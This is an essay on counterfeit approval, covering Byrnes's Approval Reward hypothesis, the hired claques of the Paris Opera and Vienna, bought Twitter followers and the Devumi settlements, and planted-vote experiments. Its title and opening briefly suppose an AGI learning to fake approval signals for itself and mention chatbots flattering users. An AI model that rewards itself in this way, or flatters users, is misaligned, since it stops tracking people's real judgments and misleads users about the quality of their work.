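# Counterfeit approval: like counts, hired applause, automated flattery, and whether an AGI could fake its own

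## Approval as a reward, and what makes an approval signal counterfeit

Counterfeit approval is a sign of approval, such as applause or a compliment, that appears without the favourable judgment it normally indicates. In the nineteenth century, singers at the Paris Opera could pay a claque, an organised group of clappers, to applaud them whether or not the clappers admired the singing. A musician today can buy ten thousand fake followers, and a chatbot may tell its user that a weak poem is brilliant.

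Approval can be faked because people can't perceive one another's judgments directly. They perceive only signs, such as clapping, a smile, or a like count under a photograph. Experiments can test how much of the pleasure remains when there is no judgment behind the sign, and the same question has lately come up about artificial intelligence. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) considers whether a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do most of what people can, should have human-like social motives, including a desire for approval. An AGI with that desire might learn to produce the signs of approval for itself.

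### Learning from reward

Suppose a woman tries a new bakery on her way to work and the roll is excellent. The next morning she is a little more likely to go back. If the roll had been stale, she would have been less likely to. Reward is the quantity that causes such changes. It is a positive or negative number from which a learning system learns what to seek and what to avoid.

Computer scientists write the process as a simple rule. The learner estimates how good an action is, and after each try it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. If the woman expected the roll to be worth 2 out of 10, it was worth 8, and she moves her estimate a third of the way each time, she now expects 4. After a second roll just as good, she expects about 5.3.

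*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes reward as a signal in the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating sets off, not the cheese itself. Byrnes uses "innate drive" only for the inborn circuits that issue such signals. Desires, however, are learned. Whatever the animal had in mind just before the reward comes to seem good in itself, and stays that way only as long as it keeps predicting reward. So if applause brings a reward whether or not anyone in the hall was impressed, a performer will learn to want applause.

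### The Approval Reward hypothesis

Food and warmth are obvious candidates for innate human rewards. Byrnes proposes another, which he calls Approval Reward. It is positive when people we care about seem pleased with us and negative when they seem displeased.

The proposal has to explain how genes could make admiration rewarding. Genes can build a detector for sweetness because sugar touches the tongue, but no sense organ detects admiration. A woman learns everything she knows about her colleagues and their opinions during her own life, so her genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent the fact that one of them thinks well of her. Yet that fact pleases her. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) sketches a solution.

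Byrnes starts with crude detectors in the brainstem and hypothalamus, evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain, that respond to faces, human voices and eye contact. He suggests that when one of them fires, the brain stops attending to its own bodily state for a fraction of a second and associates any feeling it represents in that moment with the other person. Because the brain has learned from its own case which representations go with pleasure, it can apply the same learning to the face in front of it. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It is fast and involuntary, unlike the effort of imagining oneself in someone's place.

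Two further settings turn the other person's apparent feeling into a reward. One marks that person as friend or enemy and fixes the sign, so that a friend's pleasure feels good and an enemy's pleasure feels bad. The other is a brief jump in arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake in the encounter and fixes the size. Byrnes draws circuit diagrams and gives no equation, but the core of the idea fits on one line:

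reward ≈ (friend or enemy) × (felt importance) × (how pleased the person seems)

His own example is a neighbour and a boss. Both count as friends, say +1 each. Give the neighbour an importance of 1 and the boss 3, and let both seem pleased to degree 2. The neighbour's pleasure is then worth 2 and the boss's 6. (The numbers are only for illustration, and Byrnes doubts that the relation is purely one of multiplication, since very high arousal can feel bad all by itself.)

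Nothing on that line refers to what the other person is thinking about, yet the circuit produces a wish for admiration rather than a general wish that others be happy. Byrnes attributes this to timing. The detectors respond most strongly when someone turns to face you, meets your eye, or walks up and says hello, and at those moments the person is nearly always thinking about you. So the circuit mostly rewards you for other people's pleasure when they are thinking about you. When a friend is happy about something else, the same circuit yields what he calls Sympathy Reward.

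Byrnes has changed his mind about whose approval counts most. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he wrote that he would be far happier to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that some obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. He believed then that the more we admire someone, the more we want their admiration. His 2024 account ties this desire to how important the person feels to us instead, which explains why approval from a boss we only mildly like can still delight us. It also fits his nine-year-old, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a visiting four-year-old idolised him. The official is harder for the new account to explain, because he has real power to help Byrnes. Byrnes allows many things to affect arousal, including whether someone seems larger than life. That flexibility would make the claim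 hard to test if arousal had no physical signs, but it widens the pupils within about a second.

The last part of the hypothesis is that thought alone can set off the reward. Suppose an important person says something confusing, and an hour later the listener realises it was a compliment. Byrnes holds that the reward arrives at the moment of realising, even if the listener is alone. In his example, genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has gone behind the sofa. If the negative reward could come only from the detector, closing one's eyes would stop it. So the brain also needs a component that learns which thoughts accompany the detector's firing and can then trigger the same signal without it. For approval, this means that thinking about absent friends can trigger the reward too. Byrnes notes that people can even care how they would look to a cartoon character.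 Anyone who can picture an approving audience can therefore give herself some approval.

### How far to trust it

The circuit is a conjecture, and nobody has found it. Byrnes does not know where the friend-and-enemy neurons are, but guesses that they are in the middle of the hypothalamus. He calls this part of his account "much more new and speculative" than the groundwork for it, and accepts that the whole account may be wrong. The May 2026 version is still a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, and Byrnes promises in the abstract to "sketch an answer".

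Byrnes supports this mostly with observations of ordinary life. Children want admiration from a very young age, in situations where it gets them nothing. The wish seems to occur in every culture, but its strength varies a good deal from person to person, and some psychopaths appear to lack it. Byrnes takes this pattern as a sign of an inborn drive rather than a learned strategy. The animal evidence is weaker. He cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. He concedes that a simpler mechanism, such as a liking for the squeaks of a contented rat, would explain the result equally well.

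Byrnes's essay *Against empathy-by-default* quotes a rival explanation from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2023 that feeling others' emotions follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward, and did not have to evolve as a special ability. Byrnes replies that brains can easily attach different feelings to similar things. For example, a person can like feta and dislike tofu. The disagreement matters little for the study of counterfeits, because on either view the brain responds to its own picture of what another person feels, and a good enough performance can shape that picture.

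Some of Byrnes's colleagues think people seek approval as a means to future prestige, but he thinks this theory explains less than they suppose. If people want only prestige, a singer should enjoy applause she knows is fake only if it impresses someone else, but if approval is directly rewarding, she may enjoy it even if it impresses no one.

### Esteem, the cue and the reward

Esteem, approval cues and reward usually occur together, but they are distinct. Esteem is one person's favourable judgment of another, whether or not it is expressed. An approval cue is anything perceptible that normally indicates esteem, such as applause, a like or a kind sentence. The reward is what the cue produces in the recipient. At a concert, the esteem is the listeners' good opinion of the singer, the cue is their applause, and the reward occurs in the singer's brain.

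Esteem, cue and reward can each occur without the others. A silent admirer esteems the singer but gives her no cue. A compliment she misunderstands is a cue without a reward, at least until she works it out. When she daydreams about an ovation, she gets some reward with no cue from anyone.

On Byrnes's account, the circuit that makes approval rewarding depends on how other people seem, so it can respond to signs of esteem when the esteem is absent. He points out that someone who cares about your feelings can be manipulated by the feelings you project, and that this applies to approval as much as to sympathy. Inborn detectors are also easy to fool because they respond to a few crude features, so a harmless centipede can trigger a detector for dangerous spiders. No one is born with a detector for like counts, so if they are rewarding, people must have learned to connect them with the approval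 of others.

### What makes approval counterfeit

Counterfeit approval is an approval cue produced without the esteem it normally indicates. This can happen when there is no mind behind the cue, as when a program likes every post about coffee without judging any of them.

Approval can also be counterfeit when it comes from a mind that feels no esteem. A hired clapper hears the aria and may well think it flat, but claps anyway.

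The remaining kind of counterfeit approval is praise that would have come whatever the recipient did. A teacher who writes "Excellent" on every essay may be fond of her pupils, and some of the essays may be excellent, but her comment doesn't depend on how good the essay is. Praise is contingent when a worse performance would have earned less of it.

How much a cue should change one's opinion depends on the ratio of two probabilities, the chance of the cue if the esteem is there and the chance of it if the esteem is not. Suppose a strict teacher writes "Excellent" on 80 per cent of the essays she admires and on 10 per cent of the rest. The ratio is 8, so a pupil who had thought she was equally likely to admire his essay or not should now put the odds at eight to one that she does. If she writes it on every essay, the ratio is 1 and he learns nothing from it. He cannot discover this from his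 own essay alone, so he has to see what she wrote on the others.

These kinds can overlap. An exercise app that displays "Great job!" after every run has no mind behind it and would have praised a worse run too. A hired clapper who happens to love the aria does feel esteem, but that isn't why he claps, and he would have clapped just as hard for a bad performance. His applause is still counterfeit, because "without" in the definition refers to what produced the cue.

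Undeserved praise is another matter. If an audience sincerely admires a singer who is miming to someone else's recording, its applause is a true sign of its esteem, and the fault lies in the esteem. (David Hume and Adam Smith both wrote about the pleasure people take in praise they have not earned.)

#### The polite friend

A man plays his friend a song he has written, and she says it is lovely, though she finds it dull. Her compliment is counterfeit as a verdict on the song, but it is a genuine sign that she likes him and doesn't want to hurt him. Whether he has received counterfeit approval depends on what he thinks she is approving of.

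What an approving word indicates also depends on custom. If everyone in a group says "lovely" after every song, the word normally indicates only goodwill, and a newcomer who takes it as a judgment of the song has misunderstood it. The definition therefore needs the word "normally", although this makes some cases depend on what people in a given place understand by a phrase.

#### The half-second like

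A woman scrolling through her phone sees an acquaintance's holiday photograph, thinks "nice", taps the heart and forgets about it. Her approval is slight but genuine, because she judged the photograph favourably and would have scrolled past a duller one. If the acquaintance imagines that she lingered over the photograph, he is overestimating her esteem, which is a different mistake from believing in esteem that never existed.

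If she instead taps the heart on everything he posts without looking, he would have received the like whatever the photograph, as with the teacher's "Excellent". He can't tell this like from one she gave after looking, because each adds one to the count.

### Four questions for every case

The first thing to establish about counterfeit approval is who makes it, because the maker's motive is usually the best guide to when it will appear, and so to whether it depends at all on what the recipient did. The maker may be a stranger working for a fee or a friend being kind, and quite often the recipient has paid for the approval.

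Counterfeit approval need not deceive the person who receives it. A singer who pays for applause knows what she has bought, and she hopes to mislead the rest of the audience and perhaps the manager who sets her fee. Sometimes nobody is deceived, as with the verse in a birthday card.

Cases also differ in whether the recipient knows the approval is counterfeit, and that knowledge can be partial. A person may know that chatbots flatter their users and still take a particular compliment at face value, and someone who suspects that his followers are fake can choose not to check.

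The last question is whether the cue rewards the recipient anyway, either by feeling good or by leading the recipient to do more of whatever came before it. Either effect can occur without the other. The Approval Reward hypothesis leaves the answer open. If a thought can trigger the reward, the thought that the clappers were paid might well cancel it. But if Byrnes is right, some of the machinery responds to faces and voices before any such thought occurs. Newly hatched goslings are an extreme example of a response that knowledge cannot correct. They will treat a boot as their mother if they see it at the right time, and in Byrnes's model the learning then stops permanently, so they continue to do so. People keep learning, so a cue that repeatedly turns out to have no approval behind it could stop rewarding them, but only experiments can show whether it does.

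## Hired applause: the claque at the Paris Opera

Performers bought applause long before anyone made a business of selling it. When the Roman emperor Nero acted, five thousand of his soldiers chanted his praises. In *Mémoires d'un chef de claque* (1883), a book of theatre recollections, Lan writes that Nero's advisers Burrus and Seneca gave the signal to clap. *A Brief History of the Claque* (1964) also cites a letter by Pliny the Younger, a Roman lawyer, who complained that advocates were hiring audiences for the law courts. Two of his own servants had attended for three denarii each. Pliny told his correspondent that the speaker who got the most applause was sure to be the worst, so he could judge the speakers without stopping to listen. If bad speakers buy applause more often than good ones, loud applause is evidence that a speech is bad.

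In the sixteenth century, the French poet Jean Daurat gave away tickets for one of his plays to people who promised to applaud it. The practice became a regular trade in Paris in 1820, when an agency opened to supply theatres with clappers, and within ten years a manager could order as many as he wanted. Parisians called the clappers "Romans", after their ancient predecessors, or "knights of the chandelier", because most sat in the middle of the pit, under the great chandelier.

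### Véron and Levasseur

The most famous claque worked at the Paris Opera under Louis Véron, who directed the Opera from March 1831 to August 1835. Véron had trained as a doctor and, according to the Paris Opera's *Louis-Désiré Véron (1798-1867)*, made his fortune from cough drops. The new government let him run the theatre at his own risk, so he had good reason to manage its finances carefully. Drysdale (2000), in *Louis Veron and the Finances of the Academie Royale de Musique*, examined the annual accounts and found that he dismissed staff, lowered salaries, negotiated lower prices for scenery and costumes, and cut the number of free seats. Drysdale estimates that Véron grossed about 936,000 francs in total from the Opera, at a time when an estate of 500,000 made a Parisian rich.

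Auguste Levasseur, the head of the claque, received a good many seats to hand out to his men. *Auguste and His Claque* (Crosten, 1946) describes prepared applause as a normal part of each of Véron's productions and says that Véron relied on Levasseur for it completely.

The music critic George Hall, writing for the company Opera Holland Park, explains how Levasseur worked. He studied the libretto and score of a new piece, and the management let him attend rehearsals. He then brought Véron a plan for the applause, which, as The Rehearsal Studio's *Putting the Claque in its Proper Perspective* (2012) relates, had to produce the general reception that Véron wanted. Sometimes he suggested changes to the piece itself, and sensible composers listened. Hall quotes Hector Berlioz on the "marvellous talent" with which Auguste directed the modern repertory, and on the excellent advice he gave to authors.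 (Berlioz wrote satire about the claque, so he may not have meant every word.)

On the night, Levasseur arrived early, gave out the tickets and told his men when and how to show their approval. He wore bright colours so that they could see him and follow his lead. The plan was for their enthusiasm to grow through the evening and peak at the final curtain calls, since an opera that drew its loudest applause in the first act would have seemed to get worse as it went on.

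Hall writes that the men were stationed around the auditorium to make the applause sound spontaneous, but the name "knights of the chandelier" suggests a single block. Both can be right if most of the men sat in the pit and a few helpers sat elsewhere. The group in the pit could be large. *Dictionnaire des coulisses ou vademecum*, a theatre dictionary of the period, lists the invasion of the pit by two hundred claqueurs among the abuses of the stage.

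Claques sold other reactions besides clapping. Thomasseau (2008), in *Claque*, mentions women who wept into handkerchiefs at sad plays and men who laughed at vaudevilles, the light comedies of the day. Some members called for encores. Others learned the piece by heart and pointed out its merits to their neighbours between the acts. Satirists described a friendly hiss, in which a man in a dark corner hissed just after a singer's finest moment and the indignant audience applauded her twice as hard.

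Tears and laughter were probably more convincing than clapping, because people are more likely to clap out of politeness than to weep. But the claque used them mostly in the spoken theatre. At the Opera it usually supplied applause and shouts of "Bravo!"

### Who paid whom

A theatre paid its claque largely in tickets. The chief gave some to his helpers and sold others, often at a reduced price to people who would clap in return. Singers paid the chief separately for extra support. Hall repeats a claim that Levasseur's yearly income equalled that of the Opera's stars, and Thomasseau counts him among the richest of the Paris chiefs.

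The post of claque chief was valuable enough for men to buy it. *A Brief History of the Claque* reports that one claqueur, whose memoir was published in 1829, had paid 6,000 francs to become chief at the Opera. Drysdale puts a male servant's wages at about 430 francs a year, so the post cost nearly fourteen years of a servant's wages. He must have expected to make a good deal of money from the singers and the ticket trade.

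Flame Tree Pro's *The Claque* lists prices of five francs for ordinary applause, 12.5 for groans and 15 for renewed applause, but it names no source, and the list's origin is doubtful. If the figures are genuine, they make better sense as what a client paid for each effect than as what each clapper received. Paying a hundred clappers five francs each would have cost 500 francs a night, more than the servant earned in a year.

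### Moving the rest of the audience

People paid for applause partly because the rest of the audience might think it was genuine, or might join in even if they did not.

Clapping spreads from person to person. For *The dynamics of audience applause* (2013), Mann, Faria and colleagues filmed 107 students at the University of Leeds in six groups of 13 to 20. Each group watched two seven-minute talks by other students, producing twelve rounds of applause in all. The students thought their task was to record the speaker's body language, so they had little reason to think about their own clapping. On average, the first clap came 2.1 seconds after the talk ended, the last person joined in 2.9 seconds later, and the whole round lasted about six seconds.

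The researchers compared several explanations of when each person began. People might have started independently, or reacted to the first clap, or copied the person in the next seat, or responded to how much of the room was already clapping. The share of the room explained the data best, and adding the influence of neighbours only made the explanation worse. As a formula:

rate at which a silent person starts, per second ≈ 2.15 × share of the audience already clapping

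When one person in an audience of twenty is clapping, each silent person has about a 10 per cent chance of starting within the next second, if nobody else starts first. With five people clapping, the chance rises to about 42 per cent.

If the same rule held in an opera house with 2,000 seats, a single clapper would need about three and a half seconds to get half the audience clapping, and a hundred planted clappers would need about 1.4. The two seconds or so that the claque gained could matter, because an orchestra may move on quickly after an aria, and applause that starts late may not start at all. But the estimate extrapolates a long way, from a seminar room of ten metres by twelve to a theatre where people hear one another less evenly. If neighbours have no special influence, Levasseur's scattering of his men did little to spread the clapping, though it did help to hide that they were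 a group.

Stopping was also contagious. The proportion of people who had already stopped influenced a person's decision to stop more than ten times as strongly as the number of claps that person had given. A claque could therefore lengthen an ovation by clapping longer.

Mann and colleagues also ran their model 10,000 times with the same settings. Most rounds of applause came to between 9 and 15 claps per person, but some passed 30. The length of applause is therefore a poor guide to how much an audience liked a performance, even when nobody has been paid to clap. This made the claque's work easier, because listeners could not tell from the length of an ovation whether it had been paid for or had run long by chance.

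The experiment did not test the hardest part of a claque's job, which was getting people to clap who otherwise wouldn't have. The researchers had told the students to applaud because the speakers were volunteers, and 104 of the 107 did, so the students only had to decide when to clap. The researchers also didn't plant anyone in the audience, as later experimenters did with votes online.

The evidence on how claques affected reluctant audiences is only anecdotal. Joseph Wechsberg, who later became an opera critic, belonged to the Vienna claque as a music student in the 1920s, and Hall retells several stories from his memoirs. Schostal, the claque's leader, auditioned his recruits, and Wechsberg's test was to start the applause after an aria in *Rigoletto*. He clapped nervously, and the whole house followed. A rich manufacturer later offered Schostal 1,000 schillings, when a leading tenor usually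 paid 40, to secure a warm reception for his wife's debut as Tosca. Schostal refused because he didn't think she was good enough for the house. The husband then bought hundreds of seats and gave them to acquaintances, but they clapped at the wrong moments, and the angry public began to hiss.

Hall calls these memoirs picaresque, and Wechsberg plainly enjoyed telling a good story. But Schostal's refusal makes business sense. If his people had clapped for anyone who paid, the public might have stopped following them. His standards also made the applause depend partly on the singing, since a bad enough singer could not get it at any price.

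### Insurance against silence

Véron had to worry about enemies of his productions as well as indifferent listeners. The Rehearsal Studio quotes the instructions that he later said he had given Levasseur. The claque was to end quarrels, defend the weak against the strong, set an example of politeness, and stop "unjust coalitions" against artists or works. Crosten, in a later book that the same essay quotes, tells readers to discount any philanthropy in this. Organised hostility could ruin a director's plans, and Véron wanted the prosperous middle classes to spend a pleasant evening at the Opera and come back. Applause from a disciplined claque protected the performance if a rival faction tried to wreck it.

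Singers feared silence after an aria. *Chief of Claque Defends His Calling* (Bloom, 1918) is an interview with Mr Margoles, who led the claque at the Metropolitan Opera in New York. He told Bloom that an opera might contain one aria that everybody loved and three or four harder ones that nobody applauded. The singer could not depend on the public to applaud the harder ones, so the claque started clapping and some of the audience joined in.

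Margoles's best story is about the French baritone Maurice Renaud, who always got an enormous ovation in Massenet's *Thaïs* with the claque's help. One night Renaud tried performing without it. Each act passed in silence, and the next day he hired the claque again. Margoles concluded that the audience had been waiting for its cues.

If he was right, the claque was protecting singers from a silence it had helped create. Bloom writes that opera-goers learned to leave the clapping to the professionals, who made far more noise, and that anyone who applauded alone got a cold stare from the next seat. An audience might therefore admire Renaud and still sit quietly, so its silence was no better a guide to its opinion than the ovation had been. But the story describes a single night, and the man who told it depended for his living on the belief that singers needed a claque.

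Competition gave singers another reason to pay. Once a colleague had bought an ovation, a singer who received only ordinary applause seemed to have done badly, even if the audience liked her as much as before. She then had to pay just to keep up. If everyone in the cast paid, the chief grew richer and the public could not tell from the applause who had sung best.

### The singer's own need to hear it

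A performer might also want the sound for its own sake, whatever it did to the audience, as the Approval Reward hypothesis allows.

Margoles, who gives the fullest testimony, told Bloom that no artist could pour out heart and soul for a whole evening without some response from the house. He compared an aria to an acrobat's feat, after which the performer needs encouragement to attempt the next. Even Jean de Reszke, one of the most admired tenors of his time, supposedly kept a claque ready in case the house failed to applaud, because he knew he could not finish the performance without applause at the usual points. In his 1930 newspaper article *An Indiscreet "Claque"*, George Cecil likewise describes Paris opera singers who were "unable to perform" unless they were certain of applause and who spent considerable sums to secure it.

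This evidence is thin. Margoles sold applause, so he had a reason to call it a necessity, and he reports what de Reszke felt without quoting him. Cecil was a journalist who disapproved of the whole practice. Véron's instructions to Levasseur are about order in the theatre, and Berlioz's remark is about Levasseur's skill. No singer in these accounts says that applause she had bought made her feel admired.

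Even if Margoles told the truth, the need he describes may have had little to do with approval. He says singers were so used to applause at certain moments that its absence would throw them off, just as a missing passage in the orchestra would. The claque also helped with technique by coming in at the end of a long high note, so the singer did not have to worry about finishing it cleanly or about an awkward pause afterwards. Even a singer who cared nothing for praise would have had good reason to pay for applause at these moments.

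A better case would be a singer who paid for applause that could neither impress anyone nor help her sing. The closest example comes from Rudolf Bing, who took charge of the Metropolitan Opera in 1950. He wrote that one of his singers gave occasional parties for her claque, sang to them and called them "my children". She seems to have valued them for more than their effect on the box office. But people who came to her parties to hear her sing may well have admired her, so some of their applause may have been sincere.

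### Applause as a threat

In Paris in the 1820s, a claque chief would approach a playwright before a premiere, or a singer before a debut, and demand tickets or money in return for applause. Those who refused could expect silence or worse. Thomasseau notes that claques hired themselves out to hiss as well as to clap, and that authors and actors feared the chiefs.

Silence was the more convenient weapon, because nobody could prove it was meant to harm. As Margoles put it, any opera-goer has the right to applaud or keep still. Satirists described managers who used this to get rid of unwanted performers. In their accounts, the claque sat motionless for two nights, and then the manager regretfully told the performer that the public did not appreciate him. They added that the trick could fail if people in the boxes noticed the unnatural quiet, guessed the reason and cheered the performer through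 the piece.

Claques elsewhere made more open threats. Margoles, defending his own profession, called the claque in Madrid highwaymen and blackmailers who hooted at anyone who did not pay. Much later, when the English baritone Sir Thomas Allen was rehearsing in Florence, two men came to his dressing room, complimented his singing and explained that they led the applause and that singers paid for it. He told them that people in England clapped him for free, and he came to no harm. An unnamed tenor told Hall that a group in the audience at La Scala in Milan booed him because he had refused to pay, and that he would not be going back.

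Such boos are counterfeit disapproval. They raise the price of applause the way a real threat raises the price of protection, because the singer pays partly to keep the claque from booing her.

### Bans, manners and survival

In 1924 the management of the Vienna opera tried to end the claque by making every singer promise, on pain of dismissal, to have nothing more to do with it. Wechsberg recounts that the tenor Alfred Piccaver then invited Schostal to his home, received him in the bath and apologised that he could do nothing. As Schostal was leaving, Piccaver remarked that he had lost something, and Schostal found two 20-schilling notes under the washbasin. At *Pagliacci* that night the claque stayed silent after the other numbers and gave Piccaver's main aria a huge ovation.

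At *Faust* the next evening no singer had paid, so Schostal's people ignored them all and cheered the ballet. Two of the leading women sent their husbands to him the following morning, and the rest of the cast soon gave in. The singers would have saved money if they had all kept the promise, but each stood to gain by breaking it first, and the management could not easily tell who had broken it.

Bing did no better in New York. He put a private detective in the standing-room queue, made threats, and once announced that he would abolish standing room, but did not do so. He complained that even after he had barred the claque, a singer could meet a friend at home, the friend could buy tickets, and people would arrive with every right to come in. In February 1962 the Metropolitan gave its audience a printed warning about noisy demonstrations "usually led by the paid claque" and again threatened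 to cut standing room.

Changing manners probably did more than the bans to end the claque. The conductors Gustav Mahler and Arturo Toscanini discouraged claques as part of a stricter concert etiquette, under which audiences listened quietly and clapped only at agreed moments. This gave claques fewer chances to applaud, and stray clapping annoyed people who had come to hear the music. By the late twentieth century the practice had mostly died out.

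The Bolshoi Ballet in Moscow still had organised applauders in 2013, a year after The Rehearsal Studio called the claque a thing of the past, and Hall believes that claques continue in Italy. In Palermo in 1982 he watched fifteen or twenty youths enter a nearly empty gallery during *Simon Boccanegra*, just as the bass began his first aria. They cheered when it ended and left as the music resumed, presumably to go to a bar. They returned towards the end of the next important number, a duet, ready to applaud.

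## Purchased followers, likes and stars

A fake account on a social network can follow thousands of customers at once, whereas a claqueur had to be in the theatre and could clap for only one singer at a time. Following another customer costs the account's owner almost nothing. In late 2017, a follower on Twitter (now X) sold for less than two US cents.

Buying followers is also easier than organizing hired applause. Levasseur had to make his men sound like a delighted public by having them make the right noise at the right moment. Someone who buys followers only has to raise the number on a profile, since few visitors look through the accounts behind it.

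### How the trade works

Many fake followers are bots, which are accounts run by a program. The crudest have no photograph and a jumble of letters for a name. Better ones copy a real person's identity. The Irish Times' *The numbers game*, which reprints a New York Times investigation from 2018, describes a teenager in Minnesota whose name, photograph and profile text appeared on an account she had never opened. The account advertised Canadian property, cryptocurrency and a radio station in Ghana. People who make such copies change the user name slightly, for example by swapping a capital I for a lower-case L, which looks much the same on a screen. Some victims have stopped using Twitter, while others still post.

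Other fake approval comes from real people. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes how people trade stars on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. A star is a one-click sign of appreciation, though some users also treat it as a bookmark. Merchants sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, through their own websites, messaging apps or online marketplaces. Some programmers join exchanges to star one another's projects. A project may also offer gifts to anyone who stars it. The database project OceanBase did this, and its technical chief later apologised.

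When two programmers exchange stars, both may be good judges of code, but neither needs to look at the other's work. A star given only to get a gift is counterfeit even if the giver likes the project, just as hired applause is counterfeit even if the clapper loves the aria.

Most individual buyers get their bots from retailers, which buy them on wholesale sites from anonymous bot-makers. Some of the wholesalers accepted only cryptocurrency. On Peakerr, one of the wholesale sites, a thousand English-language bots with photographs cost a little over a dollar. Devumi, an American retailer, charged $17 for the same quantity. For the extra money, the customer got a polished website, a money-back guarantee and a promise of secrecy.

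Prices also depended on the kind of approval. According to Gizmodo, 100 YouTube subscribers sold for $29 and 250 YouTube likes for $30, or 29 cents per subscriber and 12 cents per like. Both cost far more than a Twitter follower.

The platforms forbid the trade and try to detect it, with mixed success. Some detection methods assume that fake likes arrive in bursts, but according to He and colleagues, some sellers evade these methods by imitating the habits of ordinary users. The recipient also learns less from inspecting her own followers as the imitation becomes more convincing.

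### Devumi and its customers

Devumi listed a Manhattan address but worked from a small office suite above a Mexican restaurant in West Palm Beach, Florida. Its founder, German Calas, denied that it sold fake followers. The New York Times set up a test account and ordered 25,000 followers for $225, just under a cent each, according to the Irish Times' *US company sells over 200 million twitter followers*. The first 10,000 or so looked like real people. The rest had no profile pictures, and their names were mostly fragments of words and numbers.

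The reporters estimated that Devumi drew on at least 3.5 million automated accounts and had supplied more than 200 million Twitter followers, which would mean it had sold each account about 57 times on average. At least 55,000 of the accounts used the personal details of real Twitter users, some of them minors. Many Devumi bots followed around 2,000 customers, so a single copied identity could earn the company about $30.

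The New York Times put its total sales at more than €4.8 million over a few years, a third of it from Twitter followers. The Star's *New York settles with sellers of fake online followers, likes* (2019) reports the state attorney general's figure of about $15 million from roughly 250,000 sales between 2015 and 2017, an average of about $60 each. The $15 million also covers other companies that Calas owned, which may explain part of the difference.

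#### Why they bought

The customers, who included actors, athletes, pastors and models, gave various reasons for buying followers. The actress Deirdre Lovejoy said everyone did it. Jason Schenker, an economist who bought at least 260,000 followers, said nobody takes you seriously without "a noteworthy presence". Marcus Holmlund, who ran social media for the modelling agency Wilhelmina, said his supervisor had told him to buy followers or find another job, and he paid for them himself. The agency declined to comment. Hilary Rosen, a public relations consultant, called her purchases an experiment, but according to the company's records, she placed more than a dozen orders over about two years.

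Schenker and Holmlund were in much the same position as the opera singers who had to pay the claque just to keep up with their colleagues.

Buying followers could also be profitable. One company that matched influencers with advertisers estimated that a person with 100,000 followers might earn €1,600 for a promotional tweet, and a person with a million might earn €16,000. At Devumi's price of $17 per thousand, the extra 900,000 followers would have cost $15,300, or roughly €12,000 at the time. A single tweet at the higher fee would have covered that, since it brought in €14,400 more than before, as long as the advertiser didn't check whether the followers were real.

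It is unclear whether they often did so. Dan Leal, a pornographer who bought at least 150,000 followers, said the extra revenue more than covered the expense. Holmlund called the whole thing a scam that did nothing for engagement, and neither of them gave figures.

No buyer quoted in the investigation says the followers made him feel liked. But the reporters mostly approached well-known people who had something to sell, and people find it easier to admit to a business expense than to loneliness. Nobody asked most of Devumi's more than 200,000 customers why they bought.

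#### Buyers who did not know

Some recipients may have believed the approval was real. According to Gizmodo, New York's attorney general found that Devumi had deceived some of its own customers, who thought they were paying for genuine engagement. These customers could enjoy their new followers without having to pretend they were real.

The recipient may also not know about the purchase, whereas a singer at the Opera would have found it hard to have a claque without learning that it was paid. An employee at the branding agency of Kathy Ireland, a former swimsuit model, spent about €1,600 on 300,000 followers for her account, and her spokeswoman said he had acted without her authorisation. Someone in that position might see the number rise and think that more people admired her.

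#### The settlements

On 30 January 2019 the attorneys general of New York and Florida announced settlements with Devumi, which had already closed. Proskauer's *In Groundbreaking Settlements, Attorneys General Find Fake Social Media Engagement Illegal* (2019), a law firm's commentary, describes them as the first in the United States to treat selling fake engagement as illegal deception. New York called the engagement fake because it was presented as the "authentic favor of actual people" when no real person had produced it, or when the person who did had no genuine interest. That description is very close to the definition of counterfeit approval, and it covers paid human clickers as well as bots.

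The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the US, sued Devumi in October of that year. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2019), Devumi filled more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers and made over 32,000 sales of YouTube views and 4,000 of YouTube subscribers. It also took more than 800 orders for followers on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. These LinkedIn buyers included investment banks, management consultants and public relations firms, whose clients have particular reason to care about reputation.

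The FTC alleged that Devumi had supplied its customers with the means to deceive other people. A false follower count can affect whom a firm hires or what music someone buys, so the complaint presents employers, investors and listeners as the victims, and Devumi's customers mainly as the people who deceived them.

Calas settled with the FTC, which announced an order banning him and the company from selling social media influence. The order also imposed a judgment of $2.5 million, the sum the business had allegedly paid him, but would suspend the rest once he had paid $250,000. If the New York revenue figure is right, $250,000 is less than 2 per cent of what the companies took in over three years.

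### Planted votes and real ones

People who buy followers usually hope these will attract others. Rand Fishkin, the founder of a marketing software company, told The New York Times that people who see a high count assume the account is important and become more likely to follow it or share its posts. A high count may also make platforms more likely to recommend the account, since they use follower counts to help decide what to suggest.

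It is hard to tell from watching buyers whether fake approval attracts real fans. People who pay for followers may also advertise more, post more often or have a new album to sell, and any of these could bring in real fans. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the fake approval.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) planted votes on a website where users vote comments up or down. According to *Meta*, a post about the study on the discussion forum LessWrong, the researchers gave randomly chosen comments an up-vote and compared them with a control group. The planted votes reflected nobody's opinion, and because they were assigned at random, the comments that received them were no better on average than the others.

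A single fake up-vote made people 32 per cent more likely to up-vote a comment, so a reader who would normally have up-voted 5 comments in 100 would now up-vote between 6 and 7. It also raised the comments' final ratings by 25 per cent on average.

The effect lasted because the real votes that followed also influenced later voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that what happens to a comment early on changes the ratings it gets later. Two equally good comments can end up with different scores because one had a lucky start, and someone who plants a vote is creating that start deliberately.

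Readers tended to correct fake down-votes, so the damage did not build up as the benefit of fake up-votes did. The experiment did not establish why, but readers may see an undeserved low score as unfair to the author and an undeserved high score as harmless. The satirists who described the Paris claque's friendly hiss evidently had a similar reaction in mind. The result suggests that buyers gain more from planting praise for themselves than from planting criticism of a rival.

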